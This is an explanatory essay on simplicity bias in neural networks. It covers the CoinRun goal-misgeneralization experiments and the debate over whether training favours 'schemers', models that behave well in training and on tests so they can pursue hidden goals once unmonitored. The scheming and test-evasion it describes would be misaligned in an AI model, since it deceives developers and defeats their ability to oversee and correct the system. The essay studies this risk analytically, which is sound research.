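# Simplicity of input-output functions and simplicity of internal mechanisms in neural networks

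## Functions, mechanisms and what training can observe

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple solution when many solutions fit their training data. "Simple" can describe either the function a network computes, which maps every possible input to an output, or the mechanism, which is the internal procedure the network uses to compute that function. Most of the evidence for simplicity bias concerns functions. But some of the most important conclusions people draw from it are about what goal an AI system has, and a goal, if a network has one, is part of its mechanism.

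### Weights, loss and probability

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a fixed non-linear operation and passes on the result. A complete setting of the weights determines the function the network computes, and the parameter-function map takes each setting to its function. Many settings can produce the same function. For instance, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs.

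Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward instead of a correct answer to copy, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable.

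Training starts from random weights and uses the batches in random order. The computer generates both from a number called the random seed, so changing the seed changes the starting weights and may change the trained model. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) cites several studies in which different starting weights led to models of different quality after training converged.

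Arguments about what training will produce also use Bayes' rule. A hypothesis has a prior probability before the data come in and a posterior probability afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. So data cannot shift the odds between two hypotheses that predict the data equally well. If one started out three times as probable as the other, it is still three times as probable after a million examples.

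Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write the rule out for regions of weight space, the space in which each point is one complete setting of the weights. Let $\varphi(w)$ be the prior density at the setting $w$, and let $\ell_n(w)$ be the average loss on $n$ examples, where the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to it. The posterior probability of a region $U$ of the whole space $W$ is then

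$$p_n(U) = \frac{\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int_W e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw}.$$

Suppose the loss has the same value throughout two regions, $U$ and $V$. The exponential factor then cancels in the ratio $p_n(U)/p_n(V)$, leaving the ratio of their volumes under the prior. A Bayesian learner's preference between equally good solutions must therefore come from the prior. This learner is an idealisation, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

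### Three kinds of sameness

Two models are training-equivalent if they give the same outputs on all training inputs, and function-equivalent if they give the same outputs on every possible input. They share a mechanism if they reach their outputs by the same internal procedure. Function-equivalent models are always training-equivalent, but they can have different mechanisms.

*Sum of 1 to n* (Wermelinger, 2024) gives two programs for adding the integers from 1 to n. One uses a loop to add each number to a running total, and the other returns n(n+1)/2. Both pass the same four tests, with n equal to −1, 1, 4 and 7. At n = −5, there is nothing to add, so the answer should be 0. The loop never starts and returns 0, but the formula gives (−5)(−4)/2 = 10. If the four tests had been training data, the two programs would have been training-equivalent but not function-equivalent.

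Wermelinger then adds a line to the formula program so that it returns 0 whenever n is below 1, and the two programs now agree on every integer. Testing could not have established this. The University of Toronto's *Justifying Correctness (Beyond Using Test Cases)* explains why, using nearly the same pair of programs. No finite set of test cases can cover every integer, so it takes a theorem to show that the sum of the integers from 1 to n equals n(n+1)/2 for every positive n.

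The loop and the formula still differ in mechanism. At n = 1024 the loop performs 1,024 additions and takes about 200 times as long as the formula, so running time would distinguish the two programs even though their outputs would not. Running time would not distinguish two standard feedforward networks with the same architecture, because they carry out the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever their weights are. Almost everyone would call the loop and the formula different procedures, but the general criterion for when two programs implement the same algorithm is disputed. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no equivalence relation between programs captures it.

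### The CoinRun agent

The standard example of training-equivalence in AI comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

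Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) state the ambiguity formally in *CoinRun*. Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for getting to the right-hand end. On the training levels R = R′, so any policy optimal for one is optimal for the other. Their agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a crude policy of moving right and sometimes jumping hit the coin by accident in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

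Equal reward is a weaker condition than training-equivalence, because two agents could jump at different moments and both reach the coin. A training-equivalent pair would be a coin-seeker and a right-goer that press the same buttons on every training level. The training data does not rule out such a pair.

A third candidate, "go to the wall", also fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through. Yet the part of the model that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Behaviour alone could not establish this about the mechanism, because an agent that registered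 the coin and passed it by could, in principle, play every level exactly like an agent with no representation of coins.

A little extra data can distinguish the goals. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's generalization. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training-equivalence is relative to a training set, so adding one well-chosen input can end it.

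### Aligned models and schemers

Here, an aligned model behaves well in training because it has the goal its developers intended, while a schemer does so as a means to a goal they did not intend. For example, two coding assistants might write identical code throughout training, one because its goal is to produce what the user asked for, and the other because good results lead to deployment, where it expects better chances to pursue something else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" more narrowly, for a model that seeks reward in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

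These two assistants are training-equivalent. If the schemer is ever to act on its own goal, the two must behave differently on some input, perhaps convincing evidence that nobody is monitoring the system any longer. The candidates in CoinRun also behaved differently on some input, though the stakes were lower, and CoinRun's designers could see which input that was and supply it by moving the coin. A schemer, as Carlsmith stresses, behaves well on tests that developers design to reveal its motives. A new training input therefore counts only against schemers that misbehave on it, and a schemer that recognises the input as a test will not misbehave.

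Exact training-equivalence is an idealisation, since in real training a schemer could score higher or lower than a model with the intended goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a flawed reward favours models that exploit the flaw. If a wrong answer that fools the grader scores higher than an honest one, a model with the intended goal scores below a schemer that gives the wrong answer. Carlsmith notes that a schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may lower its performance. Where such differences exist, the training signal itself separates the models, and simplicity is at most one influence among several. The idealised case removes these differences to isolate the effect simplicity could have. The argument that simplicity favours schemers, because so many different goals would motivate scheming,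 also applies most strongly in that case.

### When two models agree on every input

Suppose now that the aligned model and the schemer gave the same output on every possible input, including every input that signals an unguarded moment. (For models that choose their words partly at random, this means giving every output the same probability.) The schemer would then behave exactly as the aligned model does, in deployment as well as in training, and would cause no harm that the aligned model would not also cause. A schemer is therefore dangerous because of its function, specifically what it does on some inputs outside the training set. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motives matter in practice for the same reason, because they help predict behaviour in deployment when behaviour in training is identical.

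The mechanism also matters for function-equivalent models because developers may train them further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, or edit their weights directly. The same intervention can change two function-equivalent networks differently. For example, a network with weights a and b and output a·b·x returns x for every x both when a = 1, b = 1 and when a = 2, b = ½. Suppose both versions are trained to return 2 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. After one step of gradient descent, the first has weights (1.1, 1.1) and computes 1.21x, while the second has weights (2.05, 0.7) and computes 1.435x. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) uses this effect in a training method that moves the weights to another point with the same loss and a larger gradient. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this made early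 training faster but slightly reduced the final accuracy on held-out images.

Few people would say that the two-weight networks run different procedures, so a different response to training does not prove a difference in mechanism. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example of such a difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each of their networks takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows the network's outputs over its whole input space. Visitors to a website bred one network, which draws a skull, by picking the images they liked. The researchers then trained a second network with SGD to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls are effectively identical. The bred network builds the face from symmetric parts from an early layer onwards, whereas the SGD network is a patchwork with no left-right symmetry until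 the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the SGD network smears the image.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the comparison from editing to further training. They fine-tuned both kinds of network on only one part of the picture, opening the skull's mouth in small steps and closing it again, for 30 cycles. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the SGD network's face steadily decayed. Most of the fine-tuning targets came from varying the bred network's own weights, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but it also forgot less than the SGD network on targets made with an image-editing program. In one control, they added spare units to the bred network, connected so weakly at the start that the picture did not change.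 The network forgot more when it had more spare units.

Both kinds of network degraded badly when the new target was an arbitrary X painted over one side of the skull, so the bred network's advantage depends on how well its mechanism fits the new task. The networks are also tiny, and each draws only one image. Still, the experiment shows that two networks can match over a whole input space, differ internally, and diverge when trained further. By the same reasoning, an aligned model and a schemer that agreed on every input today could behave differently after more fine-tuning.

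The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs, so any two training-equivalent models have the same loss, whatever their internal mechanisms. Their gradients can differ, as the two-weight example shows, so training could still favour one mechanism over another when both fit the data equally well. A prior over functions might rank an aligned model against a schemer if they differ on some input, but it assigns one number to each function, so it cannot rank two mechanisms that compute the same function. Ranking those would require a measure defined on the weights or on the training process. Does any measure of network simplicity rank the mechanisms of training-equivalent models, and if so, does it rate a schemer as simpler or more complex than an aligned model?

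## The simplicity argument for scheming, premise by premise

The argument that simplicity favours schemers starts with the volume that solutions take up in weight space and ends with a conclusion about goals. It needs four premises to get there:

1. Training tends to find solutions that take up a large volume of weight space.
2. Solutions with a large volume compute simple functions.
3. Networks that compute simple functions do so by simple mechanisms.
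4. The simplest mechanisms that fit the training data include more schemers than aligned models.

Much of the debate goes back to a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that SGD arrives at a given solution about as often as drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. This supports the link between training and volume. In related experiments, random weights computed simple functions more often than complex ones, which supports the link between volume and simple functions. In both cases the experimenters identified a solution by its outputs.

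Hubinger then defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network runs, which is a property of its mechanism. He gives no argument in the talk for moving from the simplicity of functions to the simplicity of mechanisms. Carlsmith makes the move openly in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*. He mentions possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions, then supposes that SGD selects for some substantive sort of simplicity and asks what would follow for goals.

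A network can compute a simple function with a complicated mechanism, so the missing premise is not true by definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so a function that is simple in this sense has at least one short program. But it also has endlessly many longer ones, and a network may run one of those instead. The two networks that drew the same skull computed nearly the same function, one with a tidy symmetric mechanism and the other with a patchwork. So even a proof that training favours simple functions would not show how trained networks compute them.

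### A world model, an optimiser and a goal

Hubinger, who calls scheming "deceptive alignment", makes the simplicity argument for a scenario in which every training run converges on essentially the same simple solution, whatever path it takes through weight space. He also assumes training so thorough that whenever a wrong goal would show up in behaviour, the developers add examples that expose it, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. The remaining candidate models all understand exactly what the developers want and differ only in why they comply.

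Hubinger describes them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible requires, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. According to Hubinger, there is essentially one way to be Christ. There are more ways to be Luther, since he could use different copies or readings of the Bible. Pascal can care about anything, so there are far more ways to be Pascal, and specifying one probably takes fewer bits.

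A second version of the argument compares the simplest member of each class. It treats a model as having three parts: a world model (its knowledge of how the world works), an optimiser that finds ways to achieve goals, and the goal itself. Writing C for code length,

$$C(\text{model}) = C(\text{world model}) + C(\text{optimiser}) + C(\text{goal}).$$

All the candidates must understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be the same for each and only the goal to vary. A Christ has to contain the whole training objective, and a Luther has to contain something that reliably picks it out. A Pascal needs only the simplest long-term goal, such as having more paperclips, whose description stays the same length however complex the training objective is. So for a complex enough objective, the schemer has the shortest code.

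If every extra bit of code halves a model's prior probability, a schemer whose goal is Δ bits shorter starts out $2^\Delta$ times as probable as the aligned model. With a gap of 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, which Hubinger thinks developers could perhaps overcome. With 10,000 bits, they might have to redesign training. Hubinger doesn't say which figure is closer to the real gap. He also says that real models will probably be messier than this picture, and that schemers are slower because they must work out from their own goal that they should cooperate for now. He doubts that this disadvantage would prevent scheming, since selecting for speed seems to hurt generalization. In one set of translation models, those just big enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

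### Whether a schemer needs the training objective too

Commenters on the talk objected that the argument leaves out the complexity of the schemer's knowledge of the training objective. To do well in training, the schemer must represent what the developers will reward. If only the schemer stores this in its world model, its world model is more complex than the aligned model's. If both models store it, the aligned model's goal can be a short reference to that stored information, perhaps no longer than the schemer's reference to paperclips.

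Hubinger answers that a schemer can work out what the developers want each time it runs, so its weights never have to specify it. This information can appear only in the activations, the temporary values a network computes while it processes an input. In the extreme case, the world model might be little more than the laws of physics, with everything else derived from them. One commenter who had pressed the objection accepted this defence after a conversation with Hubinger.

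An aligned model could do the same derivation, though. It would need an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it, whereas the schemer needs a long-term goal of its own. The simplicity comparison is then between the length of the instruction and the length of the goal. Hubinger expects the instruction to be longer because it has to rule out many similar but wrong ones, such as doing whatever a particular person says or whatever a certain computer has stored. The schemer also has to distinguish these, but it can work out which one training rewards, so its goal doesn't need to contain the answer.

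A world model containing only basic physics would also take far too long to run. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a language model that could not store concepts like honesty could not derive them from particle physics before producing the next word. Once a network has to store such concepts anyway, the commenters' objection regains most of its force.

### What "simple" means

Carlsmith separates several ideas that discussions of scheming tend to conflate. He calls Hubinger's code length "re-writing simplicity", meaning the length of the program you would get by translating the network's algorithm into a language such as Python. Changing the language adds at most a constant that does not depend on the algorithm, so theorists often ignore it, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always safe here. If a schemer's algorithm is 10 bits shorter in one language, a constant of a few hundred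 bits could hide or reverse that difference.

Parameter simplicity measures roughly how few weights a network uses to encode an algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this notion, although it is less precise, because it concerns a resource that is actually limited in training. It also suggests why training would favour simplicity, since a mechanism that uses fewer weights leaves more for other work that earns reward.

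The third notion, trivial simplicity, is the same as high prior probability. Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it. Calling schemers simple in this sense only means that they are probable to begin with, so it can't explain why they would be. Similarly, if a "simple" solution means one with a large volume, then the premise that large volumes go with simple functions is true by definition and gives no evidence about a model's goals.

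Experimenters avoid this problem by measuring simplicity independently, for example by how far a compression algorithm can shrink a list of the function's outputs. But this measure also differs from re-writing simplicity. A few lines of code can generate pseudorandom numbers that no ordinary compression program will shrink. Hubinger's schemer stores little and works out a lot at run time, so its code could be short even if its outputs are hard to compress. If random weights tend to produce functions with compressible outputs, they might well be less likely to produce such a model.

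A bias towards simplicity may also not extend to goals. Carlsmith notes that one explanation for the bias is that patterns in the world are simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns predicts well. This would explain why a network might have simple beliefs but not why it would have simple goals, since (setting moral realism aside) there is no true goal for its goal to match. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may also take up weights, in which case schemers differ from other models in more than their goals.

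If training selected very hard for simple goals, we should expect schemers that want whatever is simplest. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants to maximize hydrogen after a training process focused on gold coins. He finds this implausible. Such strong selection would also undermine a schemer's motive, because a model that expects training to keep replacing its goal with simpler ones gains little by behaving well in training to protect that goal.

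Carlsmith still concedes that, other things equal, schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, because so many goals would motivate scheming that training could use whichever one takes the least capacity to add. But he thinks the capacity saved may be a tiny fraction of a large model's total.

### Counting functions

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope criticized this style of reasoning, mainly the counting argument as Carlsmith had set it out. According to that argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more schemers, and other things equal we should expect SGD to select one. Belrose and Pope reply that an argument of the same form would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly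 specific function, while one that merely memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore more memorizers, and we should expect SGD to select one.

Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. With 10,000 possibilities for each number there are 100 million possible questions, and each has 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions is

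$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those still leaves about $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions, and the share of them that gets even half of the remaining problems right was too small for the software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so one can't avoid the conclusion by denying this either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on held-out data. Many of them were close in weight space to the good networks that SGD finds by itself.

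Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If one counts only two outcomes, that an event happens or that it does not, every event has a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

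They offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument, in which simplicity should favour memorising because a memoriser could behave very simply outside its training set, for instance by giving the same answer to every new question. This parody is weaker, because the memoriser also has to store what it memorised. Picking one of 19,999 answers takes about 14.3 bits, so a table of 992 arbitrary answers takes about 14,000 bits. A program that adds needs no table, so code length correctly predicts adding over memorising.

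Belrose and Pope have a more direct argument that simplicity works against schemers. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it could get away with misbehaving. This argument is only about functions, so it does not need the premise that simple functions have simple mechanisms.

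### Counting programs and counting weights

Hubinger replied in the comments that he agreed about functions and had never meant to count them. He thought the right things to count were parameterisations (settings of the weights) or algorithms. He illustrated the mistake of counting functions with a handful of data points that lie on a straight line. According to the faulty argument, there is only one way to implement the line, but a learner that memorises the points can give any outputs elsewhere, so there are more ways to memorise and we should expect memorisation.

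For Hubinger, the error is the claim that there is only one way to implement a line. Many different programs do it, and one can take the shortest and keep adding comments or other material that has no effect. Suppose every program is a string of L bits, and that the first k bits do all the work. The other L − k bits can be anything, so the share of all strings that begin with this program is

$$\frac{2^{L-k}}{2^L} = 2^{-k}.$$

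Shorter programs have more versions because they leave more bits free. If a program for addition took 1,000 bits, it would have about $2^{13{,}000}$ times as many versions as one that used a 14,000-bit table, even though nearly all functions that fit the data are memorisers. Counting this way predicts that the network will generalize, so the parody is no longer an objection to it.

Alex Turner, who had commented on a draft of the essay, doubted that Hubinger had been counting weights all along. The talk had said that there is essentially one Christ, but swapping two units in a layer already gives a second setting of the weights for the same model. Hubinger answered that the talk had presented the argument at a very high level. Belrose argued that "only one" made sense for functions and that switching to weights made the argument weaker. She wrote that it is a substantive empirical claim that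 more weight settings correspond to schemers than to aligned models, and that this claim could easily turn out to be false. Turner made a similar point. A repaired argument would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming and how much does not, which is much harder than counting functions, and nobody had done it.

This seems right, and the straight-line example does not fill the gap. It shows that short programs have many versions among strings of bits. But a network is not a string of instructions with unused bits at the end, so the example does not show that mechanisms with short code also take up a lot of weight space. Claiming that they do assumes the link between simple mechanisms and large volumes that the original argument was missing. Belrose also denies that there is a determinate fact about which algorithm a network runs, which would leave nothing definite to count.

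She proposed that Hubinger start from the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of the functions that extremely wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a high-level property like deception. Even a successful argument of this kind would only give a prior over functions, which can't be used to rank two mechanisms that compute the same function.

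By the end, the two sides disagreed less than the essay's title suggests. Hubinger granted that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely, that applying theories of inductive bias to real systems is "quite fraught", and that models trained only to predict text are unlikely to scheme. Turner accepted that counting weight settings is far more appropriate than counting functions, and said he was not arguing that alignment is easy. His conclusion also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. Belrose allowed that scheming might follow if training weighted programs by length, but took this as a reason to reject that model of training. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said that debunking the arguments for scheming would be an important update for him. He finds a looser version of the counting argument most compelling, in which there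 seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope consider this the same mistake in a vaguer form.

### Restatements since 2025

The argument continued on the essay's page after the release of GPT-5. A reviewer asked why simplicity would not favour the intended goal, given that placing the coin randomly in a small share of CoinRun levels was enough to fix the agent. Countless strange rules also fit those levels, but seeking the coin is simpler than nearly all of them. Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A specification that ends after "the goal is" is shorter than one that reads "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next will serve as the goal. He added that the CoinRun agents were nowhere near capable of scheming,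 and that almost any goal fits the training data for a model that is.

In this version, the schemer does not even need a simple goal. If the goal takes up g bits, the aligned model has to get all of them right and is penalized by a factor of $2^{-g}$, while the schemer has no such penalty because any setting of those bits will do. But this assumes that random bits in that position usually encode a long-term goal that the rest of the model would plan around. Belrose and Pope had already argued against expecting a separate place for the goal, on the grounds that it is generally better to train a whole network for a task than to assemble it from reusable parts. Byrnes conceded that deception takes extra computation, which counts against schemers to some degree, and that the argument provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

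A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, returns to the question of what to count and compares it to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The prediction in the addition example similarly depends on what one counts, since counting functions predicts memorising and counting programs predicts adding.

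One commenter answered that AI training draws from a definite space, the possible weight settings of an enormous transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The commenter argued that some fraction of those settings would be superintelligent, and only a vanishing fraction of these would be friendly. The post's author called this a more reasonable starting point than counting abstract goals and, perhaps unlike Belrose and Pope, accepted that counting arguments carry some weight. But the same reasoning applied to DNA would predict that animals at least as intelligent as a mouse almost never have legs, since most of their possible genomes would produce legless blobs of brain. Evolution selects for legs, and training might similarly select for friendliness. The commenter's count also includes superintelligent networks that would fail training. The argument for scheming needs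 a count of the networks that pass, divided into schemers and aligned models, and neither side offered one.

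## The prior over functions given by random weights

For small networks, one can estimate how much of weight space goes to each function. Choose a probability distribution over weights, draw a setting at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat many times. The probability that a draw gives the function f is the function prior, P(f). If p(w) is the density of the chosen distribution at the setting w, and $f_w$ is the function the network computes with those weights, then

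$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_w = f]\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two functions match and 0 otherwise, so P(f) is the share of weight space that computes f. The procedure involves no training, so trained networks may or may not follow the same prior.

### Counting Boolean functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The inputs have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so a function here is a list of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination. There are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such functions, and the network can express almost all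 of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all produce different functions.

In fact, some functions came up again and again. In samples of up to $10^{10}$ draws, the frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. They fitted Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

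The formula gives a probability of about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.011% for the hundredth most common. Extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, it implies that P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude. This often-quoted figure is mostly extrapolation, since $10^{10}$ draws provide almost no evidence about functions much rarer than one in $10^{10}$. Changing the weight distribution had very little effect on the curve.

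To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 digits and counted the distinct patterns that a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm finds in it. In a sample of $10^8$ draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity. They found similar results when they measured complexity by the size of a minimised logical formula for the function, or by how often changing one or two inputs changes the output. All these measures, even the size of the logical formula, describe the function and not the network's mechanism.

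Counting does not work for larger networks because random weights rarely produce the same function twice. For an image-classifying network, the researchers instead used the Gaussian process approximation that Belrose recommended to Hubinger. They drew 250 weight settings, recorded the labels each gave to 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and calculated how probable each set of labels was. The more probable sets were again simpler, meaning that fewer photographs were close to an input with a different label.

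### Why common functions have to be simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) give the theoretical explanation in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They consider any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, and ask how often random inputs produce a given output. For a neural network, the rule is the parameter-function map, which takes weight settings as inputs and gives whole functions as outputs.

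Suppose we already have the rule. A short program can run it on every possible input and list each output with its probability. A standard coding method then gives an output of probability P(x) a binary code word of about $1 - \log_2 P(x)$ bits. An output that turns up once in 1,024 draws, for instance, gets about 11 bits. The program and the code word together are enough to reproduce x, so its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) can't be much more than the length of the code word. Rearranging gives

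$$P(x) \le 2^{-K(x) + O(1)},$$

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. Nobody can compute K(x) in general, so in practice researchers replace it with an estimate $\tilde K$ from a compression algorithm and allow for two constants, a and b, that depend on the rule:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}.$$

If a = 1, every 20 bits of extra complexity lower the ceiling on a function's probability by a factor of about a million.

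The practical version requires that the rule be simple compared with its typical outputs, that it be non-linear, and that there be many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. The rule must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, because a compression algorithm overestimates their complexity. Dingle and colleagues tested a rule that breaks the first condition. It multiplies the input by a 32 × 32 table of random 1s and −1s and keeps only the signs of the results. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. A neural network meets the first condition because its architecture has a short description, however many weights it has.

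The bound would hold even if every function were equally likely, because each would then have a tiny probability, so it does not show that networks favour any functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that a bias exists in the simplest case, the perceptron. This is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If it has n binary inputs and its random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, the number of input combinations on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2^n - 1$. With seven inputs, each of these numbers has probability 1/128. Only one function outputs 1 on no combination, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions output 1 on exactly one combination, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions should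 output 1 on about half the combinations, so the average probability of each should be much lower. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference for functions that give the same output on most inputs.

### Simple functions that are rare

The bound is only an upper bound on P(f). A theorem by Leonid Levin gives both an upper and a lower bound for a universal computer, which can run any program. If the computer runs a random string of bits as its program, it runs the shortest program for x, which has K(x) bits, with probability $2^{-K(x)}$, so x must be at least that probable. A network's weights are not programs for a universal computer, so a function can have a short program even though the network rarely computes it.

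*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives an example in which the rule folds an RNA sequence into a shape. Two of the shapes have the same estimated complexity, but random sequences produce one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape has several isolated bonds, which are hard to form, so only specially ordered sequences fold into it.

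Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studied a network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit then tests one clause, such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off". The network outputs 1 if any clause is true or, with its sign reversed, if none is. With four inputs there are 65,536 possible functions, and $10^8$ random draws of the weights produced all but 631 of them. Mingard measured a function's complexity by the length of the shortest formula of this kind that computes it. Parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of chosen inputs are on, appeared much less often than some other functions of equal complexity.

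According to Dingle and colleagues, the outputs that fall at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a total probability of at most about $2^{-\Delta+1}$ (about 0.2% for Δ = 10), up to an unknown constant factor. A random draw will therefore usually give a function near the ceiling, even though many functions are far below it. But we can't infer a particular function's probability from its complexity. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) recommends expecting simple but rare patterns by default. So a very short description of a schemer's function would show only that its prior probability could be high.

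### How architecture changes the prior

The strength of the bias depends on the design of the network. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by changing the size of the random weights in a ten-layer network with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. They used the same 128 input combinations. Larger weights weakened the preference for simple functions, but made almost no difference in ReLU networks.

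A modest weakening can have a large effect because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

When α = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. When α = 0.9, a draw is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely to land among functions that are 100 bits more complex, though each of those functions is far less likely. The tanh network with small weights was close to α = 1. With the largest weights, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but most draws gave complex ones. After training on 64 of the 128 combinations, the network with the largest weights also did much worse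 on the other 64 than the small-weight network when the target function was simple.

A prior can give every simple function more probability than any complex one and still give most of its total probability to complex functions, because there are far more of them. For Hubinger's argument, this means that comparing the simplest schemer with the simplest aligned model could give a different answer from counting all the members of each class.

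In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of designs. They evaluated untrained networks on a regular grid of points and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. ReLU networks computed simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or layers were added. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which let values bypass a layer, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Width did not affect complexity. They also built a network with no preference for slowly varying functions. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless when trained.

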